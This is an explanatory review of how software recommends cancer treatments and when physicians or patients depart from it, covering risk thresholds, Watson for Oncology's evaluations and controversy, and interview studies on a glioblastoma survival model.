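# Patient and physician views on overriding algorithms that recommend cancer treatment

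## How software comes to recommend a cancer treatment, and what it means to override it

Decision-support tools in cancer care are computer programs that give a clinician or patient a prediction, a ranking of options or a recommendation for a particular patient. The oldest apply written rules, while the newest use language models to draft a whole treatment plan. A physician normally reviews the output and may override it, which means deciding to do something else after seeing it. It is hard to discuss how freely physicians should do this without knowing how treatment decisions are made, since people were departing from expert advice long before software offered any.

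### The decision without software

Doctors usually diagnose cancer from scans and a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines. These show the type of tumour and its stage, or how far it has spread. In many hospitals, a tumour board (or multidisciplinary team conference) of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists then meets to agree on a treatment plan. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools*, observed 46 such meetings at a Beijing cancer hospital. About twenty people attended on average, and they discussed each patient for 10 to 20 minutes. Molecular biologists also attended because some of the work was precision medicine, which means choosing treatment by a patient's individual features, such as tumour mutations, instead of by diagnosis and stage alone. Of the 143 patients discussed,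 51 had genetic test results.

Patients are often absent from the meetings where clinicians discuss their treatment. For *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient* (2016), Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues observed 35 of these meetings at three head and neck cancer centres in the north of England. Board members there recognised that whichever clinician later presented the options to the patient might frame them to favour the treatment that clinician thought best.

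In the consultation that follows, the usual ideal is shared decision-making, in which the physician brings medical evidence, the patient brings personal values, and they choose together. Yung, Kay and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Computer-Based Decision Tools for Shared Therapeutic Decision-making in Oncology*. The physician learns what the patient prefers, discusses the benefits and risks of the main options with them, and makes a recommendation. The patient may then decide alone or leave the decision to the physician.

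This matters most for a preference-sensitive decision, one where the best option depends on how the patient weighs benefits against harms. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes two invented patients, Hal and Sal, who are equally ill and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either one six more months, with a good deal of suffering. Hal has put his affairs in order and has nothing to wait for, while Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months. Chemotherapy plausibly benefits Sal and harms Hal, although their medical records could be identical.

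A tumour board's plan is advice, and doctors and patients do not always follow it. Vinod, Wellege and colleagues (2021), in *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice*, traced 771 patients whose cases had gone before nine boards at an Australian hospital. Treatment matched the advice fully for 79.4% of patients, partly for 12.8% and not at all for 7.8%, or 60 people. Of those 60 cases, 17 were explained by a decision by the patient or a guardian and six by a clinician's decision, while for 22 the records did not show what had happened or why. *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies*, a systematic review, lists other illness as the most common reason (45%), followed by patient preference (35%), new clinical information (10%) and a differing opinion from the treating physician (5%).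 Professional disagreement alone accounts for a small share of cases in both sources.

### What the tools put out

Guideline rules are the simplest output. Yung and colleagues quote one from an early oncology program: if there is evidence that the disease has extended, then refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic. Anyone can read such a rule and see whether it applies.

A risk estimate is a probability. The ADNEX model, for example, uses nine facts about a woman with an ovarian tumour, including her age, the tumour's diameter and the level of a blood marker, to estimate the chance that the tumour is malignant. Such models are built from the records of past patients, called training data, and their estimates are reliable only to the extent that the new patient resembles those past patients.

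Other tools show the outcomes of similar patients instead of a single number. They search a database for people who resemble the physician's patient, then list what treatment each had and how they fared. How useful this is depends heavily on how many matches the tool finds.

Some software ranks the treatments it recommends. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* reports that Watson selected treatments from consensus guidelines and refined the selection with training from specialists at a New York cancer centre.

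The most recent kind of recommendation is a complete treatment plan in prose, written by a language model. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, OncoBrain. The clinician enters a case summary and the software asks for missing details. It then retrieves passages from guidelines, drug labels and the research literature, draws on earlier plans by experts at a cancer centre, and drafts a plan with citations and a step-by-step rationale. A separate layer screens the draft for fabricated or unsafe statements before the clinician sees it.

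The evaluation came from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Four of its authors list an affiliation with Oncobrain, Inc., but the paper declares no conflicts of interest. Nearly all the patients were fictional. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and clinicians edited them until they seemed realistic. Three groups then completed 173 reviews, scoring the plans from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Advanced practice providers are clinicians such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

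| Mean score | Five subspecialist oncologists (50 reviews) | Fourteen other physicians (78 reviews) | Eight advanced practice providers (45 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched evidence and guidelines | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| No safety or misinformation concerns | 4.80 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| Easy to review, correct or override | 5.00 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Saved time | 5.00 | 3.89 | 3.60 |

These are high marks, and I-shaped ones in places: all 50 subspecialist reviews gave the maximum for time saved and for ease of override.

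Those answers were all the same, which suggests that the scale did little to separate a good plan from a better one. Nobody scored a rival plan for comparison, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Spiess and colleagues warn that performance may differ on the "messy" records of real practice.

A second study, *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), has a stronger design. Five oncologists rated plans for 79 cases without knowing whether each plan came from the software (GatorOnco), a general-purpose language model or oncologists. GatorOnco's plans scored about as well overall as the oncologists' plans. The raters also found the machine-written plans better organised and easier to read, which may have revealed the source of some of them.

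Neither result settles how clinicians would handle a bad plan. The worry is over-reliance, or automation bias, which means following a tool's output without checking it against other evidence, even when the output is wrong. A high score for ease of override does not show that a tired physician would notice when a plan needs overriding.

Studies of these tools often report concordance, the share of cases in which a tool and clinicians choose the same treatment, but this doesn't show whether the treatment was correct. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that a physician and a tool can agree and both be wrong, and that the tool's output then only makes the physician more confident in the mistake.

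### From a prediction to a recommendation

Suppose a program predicts that a man has a 16% risk of dying within a year of an operation. Later records can test this prediction, since about 16 of every 100 such patients should die within the year. Now suppose the hospital adds a rule against operating when the risk is above 15%, so the program recommends against surgery. Unlike the prediction, this recommendation also reflects a judgement, by whoever chose the 15% limit, about which outcomes matter. The rule also ignores the man's risk without surgery, although a 16% risk is much easier to justify if his untreated risk is 60% than if it is 20%.

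Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how such a line depends on values, using the ADNEX ovarian model. They count the harm of operating needlessly on a benign tumour as 5, the harm of missing a cancer as 95, and the harm that remains when surgeons find and treat one as 15. The benefit of finding a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80. For a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones, the threshold at which to intervene is

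threshold = harm of a needless operation ÷ (that harm + benefit of a needed one) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80) ≈ 6%.

Among 100 women with a 6% risk, 94 needless operations lose 5 points each, 470 in total, while six needed operations gain 80 points each, 480 in total. Below that risk, the harm outweighs the benefit. Someone who fears a missed cancer more would accept more needless operations and set the threshold for surgery lower, perhaps at 1%.

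Changing the threshold changes the advice considerably, even though the predictions stay the same. At 6%, the model flags 98% of the cancers and clears 61% of the benign tumours. At 31%, which produces the fewest total errors, it flags 88% and clears 85%. Choosing 31% because it minimises errors treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients would do.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that guideline writers favour round numbers because they are easy to remember, and that this puts patients who fall between the round number and the best threshold at extra risk.

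In more complex software, the value judgement is harder to see. Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, built a program that simulates how a patient would respond to different treatments and recommends the one with the highest expected reward. For ovarian cancer, they set the reward at 1 if the patient became tumour-free and 0 otherwise, so nausea, nerve damage and months in hospital did not affect it. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that fixed and hidden values like these risk a return to paternalistic medicine, and asks for systems that can take in the individual patient's goals. A simpler remedy, which Wynants and colleagues favour for shared decisions when time allows, is to show patients the risk itself and let them set their own thresholds.

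### Three reasons to override

The software may have incorrect or missing information about a patient. In the Australian audit, Vinod and colleagues found no recorded performance status, a standard score of how well a patient copes with daily life, for 42.5% of patients. Software using those records would lack information that a physician can see as the patient walks in. Often the physician can correct or complete the record and run the program again, and may then have no need to override it.

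Another reason to override a recommendation is that the patient may be unlike those the model learned from. Running the model again does not help, because it has little data on similar patients. Some tools have a built-in warning. The program of Qin and colleagues excludes patients outside set limits of age and fitness, and refers a case to a clinician when the outputs of its five internal models differ too much, which happened at a rate of 39.9% in the ovarian cancer tests. Another model played the clinician in those tests, so they provide little evidence of what a real clinician would have done. This reason for overriding is also the most open to misuse, because every patient is unusual in some respect and a physician who dislikes the recommendation can always find a difference to cite. The physician needs some reason to think that the difference changes the outcome.

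Finally, the patient may want something the tool does not take into account. Better data will not remove this conflict, as Hal and Sal show, and the conflict can still mislead the physician. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see a grandchild born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by their quality) recommends palliative care. Her doctor could override it because she values time more than comfort. But the recommendation may rest on a prediction that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Unless they can see the prediction behind the recommendation, neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether overriding it would serve her wish.

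A physician can override software without rejecting its recommendation entirely. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends full-dose blood thinners, but the physician prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient fears another bleed. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which differs from both the software's recommendation and her initial plan. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject any fixed rule that physicians who disagree with the software should always defer to it, overrule it or consult a colleague. They warn that overruling a sound system can hurt people, but their example is a rollercoaster crash, and they acknowledge that there is little research on comparable cases in medicine.

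### The physician's override and the patient's refusal

A physician's decision to override a tool is different from a patient's decision to refuse the treatment a physician offers, which can happen whether or not a tool was used. A patient with decision-making capacity can turn down chemotherapy that the software, the tumour board and the oncologist all recommend, without showing that any of them was wrong. A physician who overrides a tool is exercising professional judgement on the patient's behalf and owes the patient a reason.

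Records can make it hard to tell whether a surgeon overrode the software or a patient declined its recommendation, because the patient may end up with the same treatment either way. If she says early on that she will not accept a stoma, and her surgeon therefore does not recommend the operation the software ranked highest, the surgeon has overridden the software for her sake. If the surgeon recommends that operation and she declines it, the surgeon has not overridden the software.

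The two powers are also unequal, because a patient's refusal can only take a treatment away. The man with the 16% risk may fully understand the figure and still want the operation, but he cannot get it by refusing anything. He needs a surgeon who is free and willing to override the 15% cutoff.

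## Watson for Oncology: patients accept a tool that informs their doctor

Watson for Oncology was a program that IBM sold to hospitals during the 2010s to help doctors choose cancer treatments. A doctor entered a patient's clinical details, and the program labelled each possible treatment "Recommended", "For Consideration" or "Not Recommended". The medical staff and the patient made the final choice, as Lee and Lee (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*. But a patient whose preferred treatment was labelled "Not Recommended" needed a doctor who was willing to disagree with the software, much like the man with the 16% risk.

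IBM's Watson computer became famous for appearing on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM soon promised that it would revolutionise cancer treatment, as the medical blog Respectful Insolence recalled in *IBM Watson* (2017). By 2020, hospitals in about 15 countries used the oncology program, which covered 13 types of cancer. The product has since been discontinued, but its use produced evidence about both patients and doctors.

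### Where the recommendations came from

By December 2015, IBM had loaded nearly 15 million pages of medical text into the system, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, a 2019 review. About 10,000 new articles followed each month. Physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York taught the system which treatments suited which kinds of patient, and its recommendations followed that teaching rather than the text.

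McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, report that experts at Memorial Sloan Kettering reviewed and scored the system's options for more than 550 breast cancer test cases, and that the scores went back into the system. "Recommended" then meant the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred, "For Consideration" meant an alternative with evidence behind it, and "Not Recommended" meant a treatment that might be unacceptable.

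The top label therefore recorded what one group of specialists would do, which is a judgement rather than a prediction. Once a doctor selected a treatment, the program displayed the survival rate and likely side effects, which the doctor could discuss with the patient. But it could not determine whether the patient would accept months of nausea for a better chance of living longer. As OncLive's *AI Will Converge With Physician-Directed Care* points out, datasets often contain no record of such wishes, so a doctor has to bring them into the decision.

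### What patients in New York wanted from it

For *A tool, not a crutch*, Hamilton, Genoff Garzon and colleagues (2019) held nine focus groups with 46 people who had breast, lung or colorectal cancer. Some had received chemotherapy before or after their main treatment, usually surgery. Others were having it for cancer that had spread, or were taking cancer drugs in a clinical trial.

Three themes emerged from the discussions: patients' acceptance of the tool, its implications for physicians' competence and the physician-patient relationship, and the practicalities of using it. Participants were interested in Watson, saw value in it and largely accepted it, provided it only supplemented their physicians' knowledge. They wanted strict processes to ensure that the data it presented were complete and correct, and they worried that physicians might rely on it too much.

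The last two concerns are connected, because missing data are much more dangerous when the doctor relies on the tool. Suppose a woman's record leaves out her weak heart, and the software recommends a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart. An oncologist who thinks the case through will probably catch the problem, but one who is used to accepting the top option may not. So it makes sense that patients who were happy for their doctor to consult Watson still wanted some assurance about how the doctor would use it.

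It is hard to say how far these views extend to other patients. The study's registration, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Examining Patient Preferences About the IBM Watson Oncology Clinical Decision Support System*, limited it to English speakers in the New York area who were receiving their cancer care at that hospital, a leading cancer centre. The registration lists 70 participants, while the published focus groups had 46. The hospital's specialists had also trained the tool, and McNamara and colleagues describe the investigators, who were from the same hospital, as having helped to train it.

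This could have biased the answers in either direction. Loyalty to the hospital may have made the tool more attractive, but people who already had a specialist in their type of cancer needed it less than most. Someone who sees a general oncologist in a small town might want the software to have more influence, but might also have more reason to fear over-reliance, since a generalist is less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

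The participants were also reacting to the prospect of Watson being used. Calling the tool a supplement does not settle what should happen when the doctor reads its advice and still disagrees. Researchers asked patients about this directly in later surveys. At most, these patients' condition that Watson inform the physician's decision implies that the physician must be free to reject its advice.

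### Satisfaction at a Korean hospital

Lee and Lee surveyed 285 patients at a private university hospital in Korea in 2018. A multidisciplinary team cared for all of them, using Watson for 129 and not for the other 156. In the Watson group, 86.8% said their view of the hospital had improved after treatment, compared with 71.2% of the others. No one in either group said it had worsened.

Lee and Lee conclude that Watson improved patients' perceptions, but their design cannot isolate its effect because doctors chose whether to use the software and the resulting groups were very different.

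| | Team used Watson (129 patients) | Team did not (156 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.9% | 1.9% |
| Stage 4 cancer | 14.0% | 38.5% |
| First visit | 96.9% | 82.1% |
| Better view of the hospital | 86.8% | 71.2% |

Breast cancer matters most here, because 45 of the 48 breast-cancer patients reported a positive change, the highest rate for any cancer in the survey. All but three of the 48 were in the Watson group. A rough calculation from the published counts shows that leaving out the breast-cancer patients shrinks the gap between the groups from about 16 percentage points to between 7 and 13, depending on how the three outside the Watson group answered. The remaining gap could still reflect differences in cancer stage or between doctors. The doctors who chose to use Watson may have been better at explaining things.

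The statistical adjustment does not solve this problem, because it accounted for sex and several satisfaction scores but not for cancer type, stage or whether the patient was new. Lee and Lee also overstate their result by reporting that a positive change was 2.53 times as probable with Watson. That figure is an odds ratio, and odds grow much faster than probabilities when most people report a positive change. The actual percentages were 86.8% with Watson and 71.2% without it, a ratio of about 1.2.

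Patients were not surveyed before treatment either, so nobody knows which group started with the better opinion of the hospital. The satisfaction scores barely distinguish the groups, since both averaged above 9 out of 10 on every question. Only the scores for clarity of explanation showed a statistically significant difference (9.53 against 9.24). About 77% of each group said that care from a team differed from care by a single doctor, so they may have been responding to the team more than to the software.

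Even a perfect version of this survey would have revealed little about overriding, because a patient can think well of a hospital without having any view on whether its doctors should follow Watson. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a lung-cancer study, does suggest a connection, arguing that Watson could help with trust in China, where patients increasingly distrust their doctors. That may be so, but it is nearly the reverse of the New York patients' view. They accepted the software because a doctor they relied on would review its advice. If patients trust a doctor only because the software agrees, each override weakens that trust, and a doctor who is right to disagree may hesitate to do so.

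### How often specialists agreed with it

Most published tests of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. At one annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, IBM presented studies showing agreement of up to 96%, but pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* noted that they did not suggest the technology could improve decisions. Agreement varied a good deal by cancer and country. McNamara and colleagues list an Indian study with 93% agreement for breast cancer, and a Thai study in which agreement on past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer.

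Doctors sometimes disagreed with Watson for reasons that had little to do with medicine. In one Chinese study, economic constraints were the main reason, and in a Korean study of colon cancer, the reasons included the patient's age and reimbursement plan. A doctor who rejects a drug because the patient cannot pay for it has overridden the software without finding a medical error in its recommendation.

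The agreement rate also depends on which decisions Watson's recommendations are compared with. IBM announced that Watson matched the tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in India in 90% of cases. According to the same announcement, an initial analysis found 73% agreement with the decisions the board had made about two years earlier. The 90% figure came after the board reviewed those cases in light of current science. The review was reasonable, because software shouldn't be marked down for recommending a newer drug.

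McNamara and colleagues tested Watson at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. They randomly selected the records of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer and asked three breast-cancer specialists to choose treatments without seeing Watson's advice. Not every specialist reviewed every case, so there were 223 reviews in total. The specialist chose a treatment Watson labelled "Recommended" in 78.5% of reviews and one labelled "For Consideration" in 9.4%, so Watson rated the choice as acceptable in 87.9%. In the other 12.1%, the specialist chose a treatment Watson did not recommend. Staff from IBM and from Cota, the company that supplied data for the tool, co-wrote the study.

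Seven of the 88 cases (8%) produced 59% of the disagreements. In each of the seven, at least two specialists departed from Watson, and showing them its advice did not change their choices. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Watson needed more training in these areas or that the institutions had different habits. The results give slight support to the second explanation. One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier, and she chose "Recommended" treatments more often than her colleagues did (84% against 75%), although a gap of this size could be due to chance.

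Like any concordance figure, the 87.9% does not show who was right. Watson and the Hackensack specialists might well have made the same mistakes, because the specialists who had trained Watson worked a few miles away in New York and had read much the same research. The study did not follow the women to see how they fared, so it had no independent way to judge which recommendation was better when the two disagreed.

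Two of the seven cases show that we can infer little from a disagreement alone. The women were 73 and 75, and Watson favoured a strong three-drug chemotherapy. In each case, one specialist chose hormone therapy and another chose a different chemotherapy. But the published table lists both tumours as lacking hormone receptors, and hormone drugs do very little against such tumours. Either the table contains an error or a specialist picked a treatment that was unlikely to work. The study counts both hormone therapy choices as disagreements with Watson, just as it would count a well-judged correction.

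### Older women and stronger treatment

During pilot testing, the Hackensack oncologists noticed that Watson's options for older women were more aggressive than their centre usually preferred. McNamara and colleagues report this in one sentence, without data. The seven disputed cases partly support it. Four of the women were over 70, and for three of them Watson favoured chemotherapy where at least one specialist preferred hormone therapy. For the fourth, who was 85, Watson favoured hormone therapy and all three specialists wanted chemotherapy.

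Choices like these depend partly on what the patient wants, and a woman of 77 might reasonably accept or decline chemotherapy. The study's case descriptions covered the tumour, test results, other illnesses and past treatment. As published, they include nothing about what the women wanted, so neither Watson nor the specialists had that information when they chose.

Calling Watson "too aggressive" implies that local doctors were right to prefer gentler treatment for older women. They may have learned that preference from years of listening to such patients, or they may be assuming what women of that age want. If they are assuming, Watson's recommendation of stronger treatment might usefully prompt them to ask the patient what she wants.

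### Doctors who changed their minds

The Hackensack study is also relevant to the New York patients' fear of over-reliance. McNamara and colleagues showed some of the cases to ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. Four mainly treated other solid tumours and six treated blood cancers. The oncologists chose a treatment, looked at Watson's advice and then chose again. The screen also showed what treatment similar patients had received and how many had survived, so any change in the oncologists' choices cannot be attributed to Watson's advice alone.

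| Chose a treatment Watson rated acceptable | Before seeing the advice | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer specialists (78 reviews) | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other solid-tumour oncologists (105 reviews) | 75.2% | 91.4% |
| Blood-cancer physicians (234 reviews) | 75.6% | 97.0% |

The non-specialists changed their decision in about 39% of cases, and the breast specialists in 6.4%. McNamara and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool improved the decisions of doctors who lacked expertise. Some of the changes probably were improvements, because a physician who mainly treats leukaemia may well not know the current drugs for an early breast tumour, and the advice came from people who did.

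The study defines a better decision as one closer to Watson's advice, so a doctor who followed every recommendation blindly would score 100%. After seeing the advice, the blood-cancer physicians agreed with Watson 97.0% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the breast specialists. The comparison is rough because the groups did not all review the same cases. But if the specialists had good reasons for disagreeing, some of the blood-cancer physicians, who knew least about breast cancer, were probably accepting advice they should have questioned.

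None of the doctors had a real patient in front of them, and they had less time to research each case than they might have taken in practice. A real consultation might make a doctor more careful, or a busy clinic might make a doctor more likely to accept the top option. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more. Good advice would help most in those hospitals, but doctors there are also the least able to recognise when the advice is bad.

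Andrew Seidman, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering who took part in the focus-group research, wanted studies of whether Watson led physicians to change their planned treatment and whether patients did better as a result, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. Besides the Hackensack figures, evidence on the first question includes an Indian study, reported in OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology*, in which doctors changed 13.6% of their decisions, though a critic said nobody could tell whether the changes were for the better. Concordance studies could not answer the second question, which Seidman considered more important and more difficult.

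### The dispute over unsafe advice

In September 2017, the health news outlet STAT reported in a critical investigation, also carried by Scientific American, that IBM had marketed Watson heavily without publishing any scientific paper on how it affected physicians and patients. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean cancer specialist who had used the product, said it was in its "toddler stage". A Dutch research team wrote in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, published in July 2018, that nobody knew whether Watson's advice matched guidelines or was valid in other settings.

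A more serious accusation followed that same month, that Watson had given "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied in a statement, reported by Advisory Board (2018), that distinguished between test cases and real patients. It said the distinction was important and underlined the need for testing, and repeated that the tool was meant to supplement the treating physician's judgement.

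The reply is partly fair, since developers test software to find bad recommendations before doctors use it in a clinic. But the second half of the defence relies on the physician to catch whatever testing misses. The New York patients set the same condition, and the Hackensack results suggest that physicians working outside their specialty might not meet it.

Critics also objected that IBM had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, invented patients whom doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had designed. Nathan Levitan, the chief medical officer for oncology at IBM Watson Health, defended the practice in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*. He argued that old hospital records could carry over the peculiarities of the patients treated there and might not reflect recent changes in practice. Memorial Sloan Kettering added that it had started with real patients'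 data, and that IBM later decided invented cases would work better, partly because they allowed a wider range of treatments. Yet according to STAT, IBM was still claiming to have used real patients' data.

Levitan had a point about old records, because a system that copies what doctors did five years ago will lag five years behind current practice. Invented cases avoid this problem, but they have no outcomes to check, such as whether a patient was alive three years later. Software trained on them can learn what specialists currently believe, but not where those specialists are mistaken. It is also still influenced by one hospital, because that hospital's doctors wrote the cases and decided which answers were right.

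A *Wall Street Journal* article, which OncLive quoted, found no published research showing that Watson had improved patients' outcomes, and reported that some cancer centres had stopped using it. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the tool, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

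## A survival model for brain-tumour surgery: patients, caregivers and surgeons compared

Glioblastoma is the most aggressive tumour that starts in the adult brain. Median survival is 9 to 16 months even with the fullest treatment, which usually begins with an operation. The surgeon tries to remove as much of the tumour as possible without damaging the patient's speech or movement. Patients often have little time to decide. One went into hospital on a Monday and had surgery that Wednesday.

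Neurosurgeons at Washington University in St. Louis are developing a model that uses brain scans to predict how long a patient with glioblastoma will live and how well they will function. For *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about the model between February and October 2025. Watson labelled treatments as recommended or not, whereas this model predicts an outcome and the surgeon must work out what it means for the operation. Even so, some interviewees talked about the model as though it would recommend what the surgeon should do.

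The patients and caregivers came mainly through one hospital. All were White and described strong support from the people around them. Some of those invited were too ill or too busy to take part. The model was still experimental, so the participants had to imagine how they would feel about it. The interviewers had worked with the model's developers on how to describe it, and one of the study's authors, Eric Leuthardt, helped to build the model.

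### What "90% accurate" meant

Before asking questions about the model, the interviewers told participants that it was 90% accurate for life expectancy and 94% accurate for Karnofsky Performance Status, a score of daily functioning. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that these high figures may have influenced the answers. The figures are also easy to misread. One patient imagined a doctor saying that the algorithm predicted someone would live 5.6 years, but the model makes no such prediction.

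The 90% comes from *Predicting survival in glioblastoma with multimodal neuroimaging and machine learning* (Luckett, Olufawo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used scans of 133 past patients at the same hospital to train a model to sort them into three groups: people who lived less than a year, one to two years, or more than two years. A correct prediction for someone who will live 13 months is therefore "one to two years". In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some patients and tests it on others, the model chose the right group 87% of the time. The trained models averaged 92.3% on ten patients the researchers had set aside as a further test, though ten is a very small number. Combining the results gives 90.6%.

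The model used age, sex, the thickness of the brain's outer layer on the side opposite the tumour, and the links between 15 brain networks. It did not use the patient's treatment, so it could not compare a patient's chances with and without an operation. Everyone in the data had had surgery or a biopsy, and the three survival groups differed in how often surgeons had achieved the most complete removal of the tumour.

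The 94% accuracy figure comes from a study of 102 past patients. *Predicting post-surgical functional status in high-grade glioma with resting state fMRI* (Luckett, Olufawo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict which patients would score at least 70 out of 100 at their first clinic visit after surgery. A person who scores 70 can look after themselves but cannot work. The published error rates imply that 81 of the 102 patients reached that score, so predicting it for everyone would have been right 79% of the time. They also imply that the model placed 25 patients in the poorer group, five of them wrongly.

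The dataset was too small for the researchers to set any patients aside for a final test. They also had no scores from before surgery, so a low score could reflect damage from the operation or disability that the tumour had already caused.

Karabacak, Jagtiani and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing precision prognostication in neuro-oncology*, built models from many more patients, 7,537 in all, and their results give reason for more caution. They measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best scored 0.84 for death within six months but only 0.72 for death within two years. These scores do not measure accuracy, so they do not show that the St. Louis model is worse than advertised. But they suggest that anyone who hears "90%" should ask how well the model would work for new patients at another hospital.

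### Views on predicting survival

All 13 patients named at least one benefit of using the model for prognosis, as did 13 of the 14 caregivers and 10 of the 15 surgeons. Nearly everyone also had a concern (12 patients, 13 caregivers and 13 surgeons), but the groups differed more in what worried them.

| Number who raised each point about prognosis | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) |
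|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the surgeon decide | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Helps the patient decide | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Takes more information into account | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Helps patients understand their diagnosis or quality of life | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| May be inaccurate or not apply to the patient | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| May take away hope | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Is still experimental | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Surgeon may rely on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 |
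| May confuse patients and families | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are counts of the people who raised each point, so someone who did not mention over-reliance may still have worried about it. Patients and caregivers also had an hour to talk, twice as long as surgeons. The zero for surgeons on experimental status means little, because the interviewers asked only patients and caregivers specifically about it.

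The published figures contain some mistakes too. Eight patients were concerned about wrong predictions according to the text, but only six according to the table. The paper also twice reports seven of 14 caregivers as 40%, when it should be 50%.

The surgeons worried most about accuracy. They asked what would happen to patients when the model was wrong about them, and several doubted that its training data covered enough kinds of patient. One said that even 130 people could not represent the variety of glioblastoma. Patients had a similar worry, and one said a prediction would have to account for differences in tumour type, tumour size and age.

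Five of the 15 surgeons raised over-reliance, compared with three of the 27 patients and caregivers. In groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, but the surgeons raised it more often in half the time. One patient could not imagine a neurosurgeon becoming "tethered to technology like that". Seven of the surgeons had already used AI to inform decisions about patients, so they had more reason to imagine it.

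Both views fit the Hackensack test of Watson, in which non-specialists followed the software far more readily than specialists. Surgeons who regularly treat glioblastoma are more like the specialists, so patients have more cause for concern if their surgeon sees only a few such tumours a year.

Caregivers were especially interested in what the patient's remaining life would be like. Half thought the model could help them understand this, so they could prepare for the next stage of care and make the most of the time left. One believed an accurate prediction would have led the family to refuse surgery, because they had expected the operation to add a year and it made little difference. But that family needed to know how much time surgery would add, and the published survival model predicts only which group a patient will fall into.

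### Trusting the model because of the surgeon

Most patients planned to rely on their surgeon to assess the model. One wanted to follow the doctor's opinion, "not what the computer told him to do", but liked the idea of the doctor looking for more information. A caregiver would have refused to deal with an AI program alone, but favoured one whose output a doctor would interpret and use.

In *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models*, Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023) found something similar when they interviewed 15 people with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), five relatives and ten oncologists. They showed participants a survival model's report on an anonymous patient. Patients generally said they would trust the results completely if their own physician presented them. They also wanted to know whether the model was being used in their care.

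Complete trust on those terms puts a heavy burden on the physician. A patient who believes a prediction because the surgeon presented it has not checked it, and usually cannot. If the surgeon has not checked it either, nobody has, and the patient may never find out, because a surgeon who simply accepted the prediction can say exactly the same thing as one who thought hard about it.

People can also blame the surgeon for the model's mistake and lose trust as a result. One caregiver was frightened that physicians might base a prognosis or treatment plan on the model without telling the family, and that the model might then be wrong. "Then I don't trust the physicians anymore," the caregiver said. Parsons and colleagues conclude that surgeons should explain clearly how they use the model. That explanation would be most useful if it covered what the surgeon thought before seeing the prediction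 and whether the prediction changed anything.

A few patients would not have trusted the model no matter who presented it. One said he wouldn't believe a computer and would want to talk to the doctor, but added that the doctor's estimate was a guess too, because only God knew how many days a person had left. Better accuracy figures are unlikely to change that view, and a surgeon who began the conversation with a survival prediction would be giving this patient information he had not asked for.

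The model's experimental status mattered to many of the others. Five patients and six caregivers raised it when discussing prognosis, and six of each raised it when discussing surgery. They would have felt more comfortable with an established model, but they did not refuse to let surgeons use an experimental one. One caregiver said that being "patient number one" would make them hesitate.

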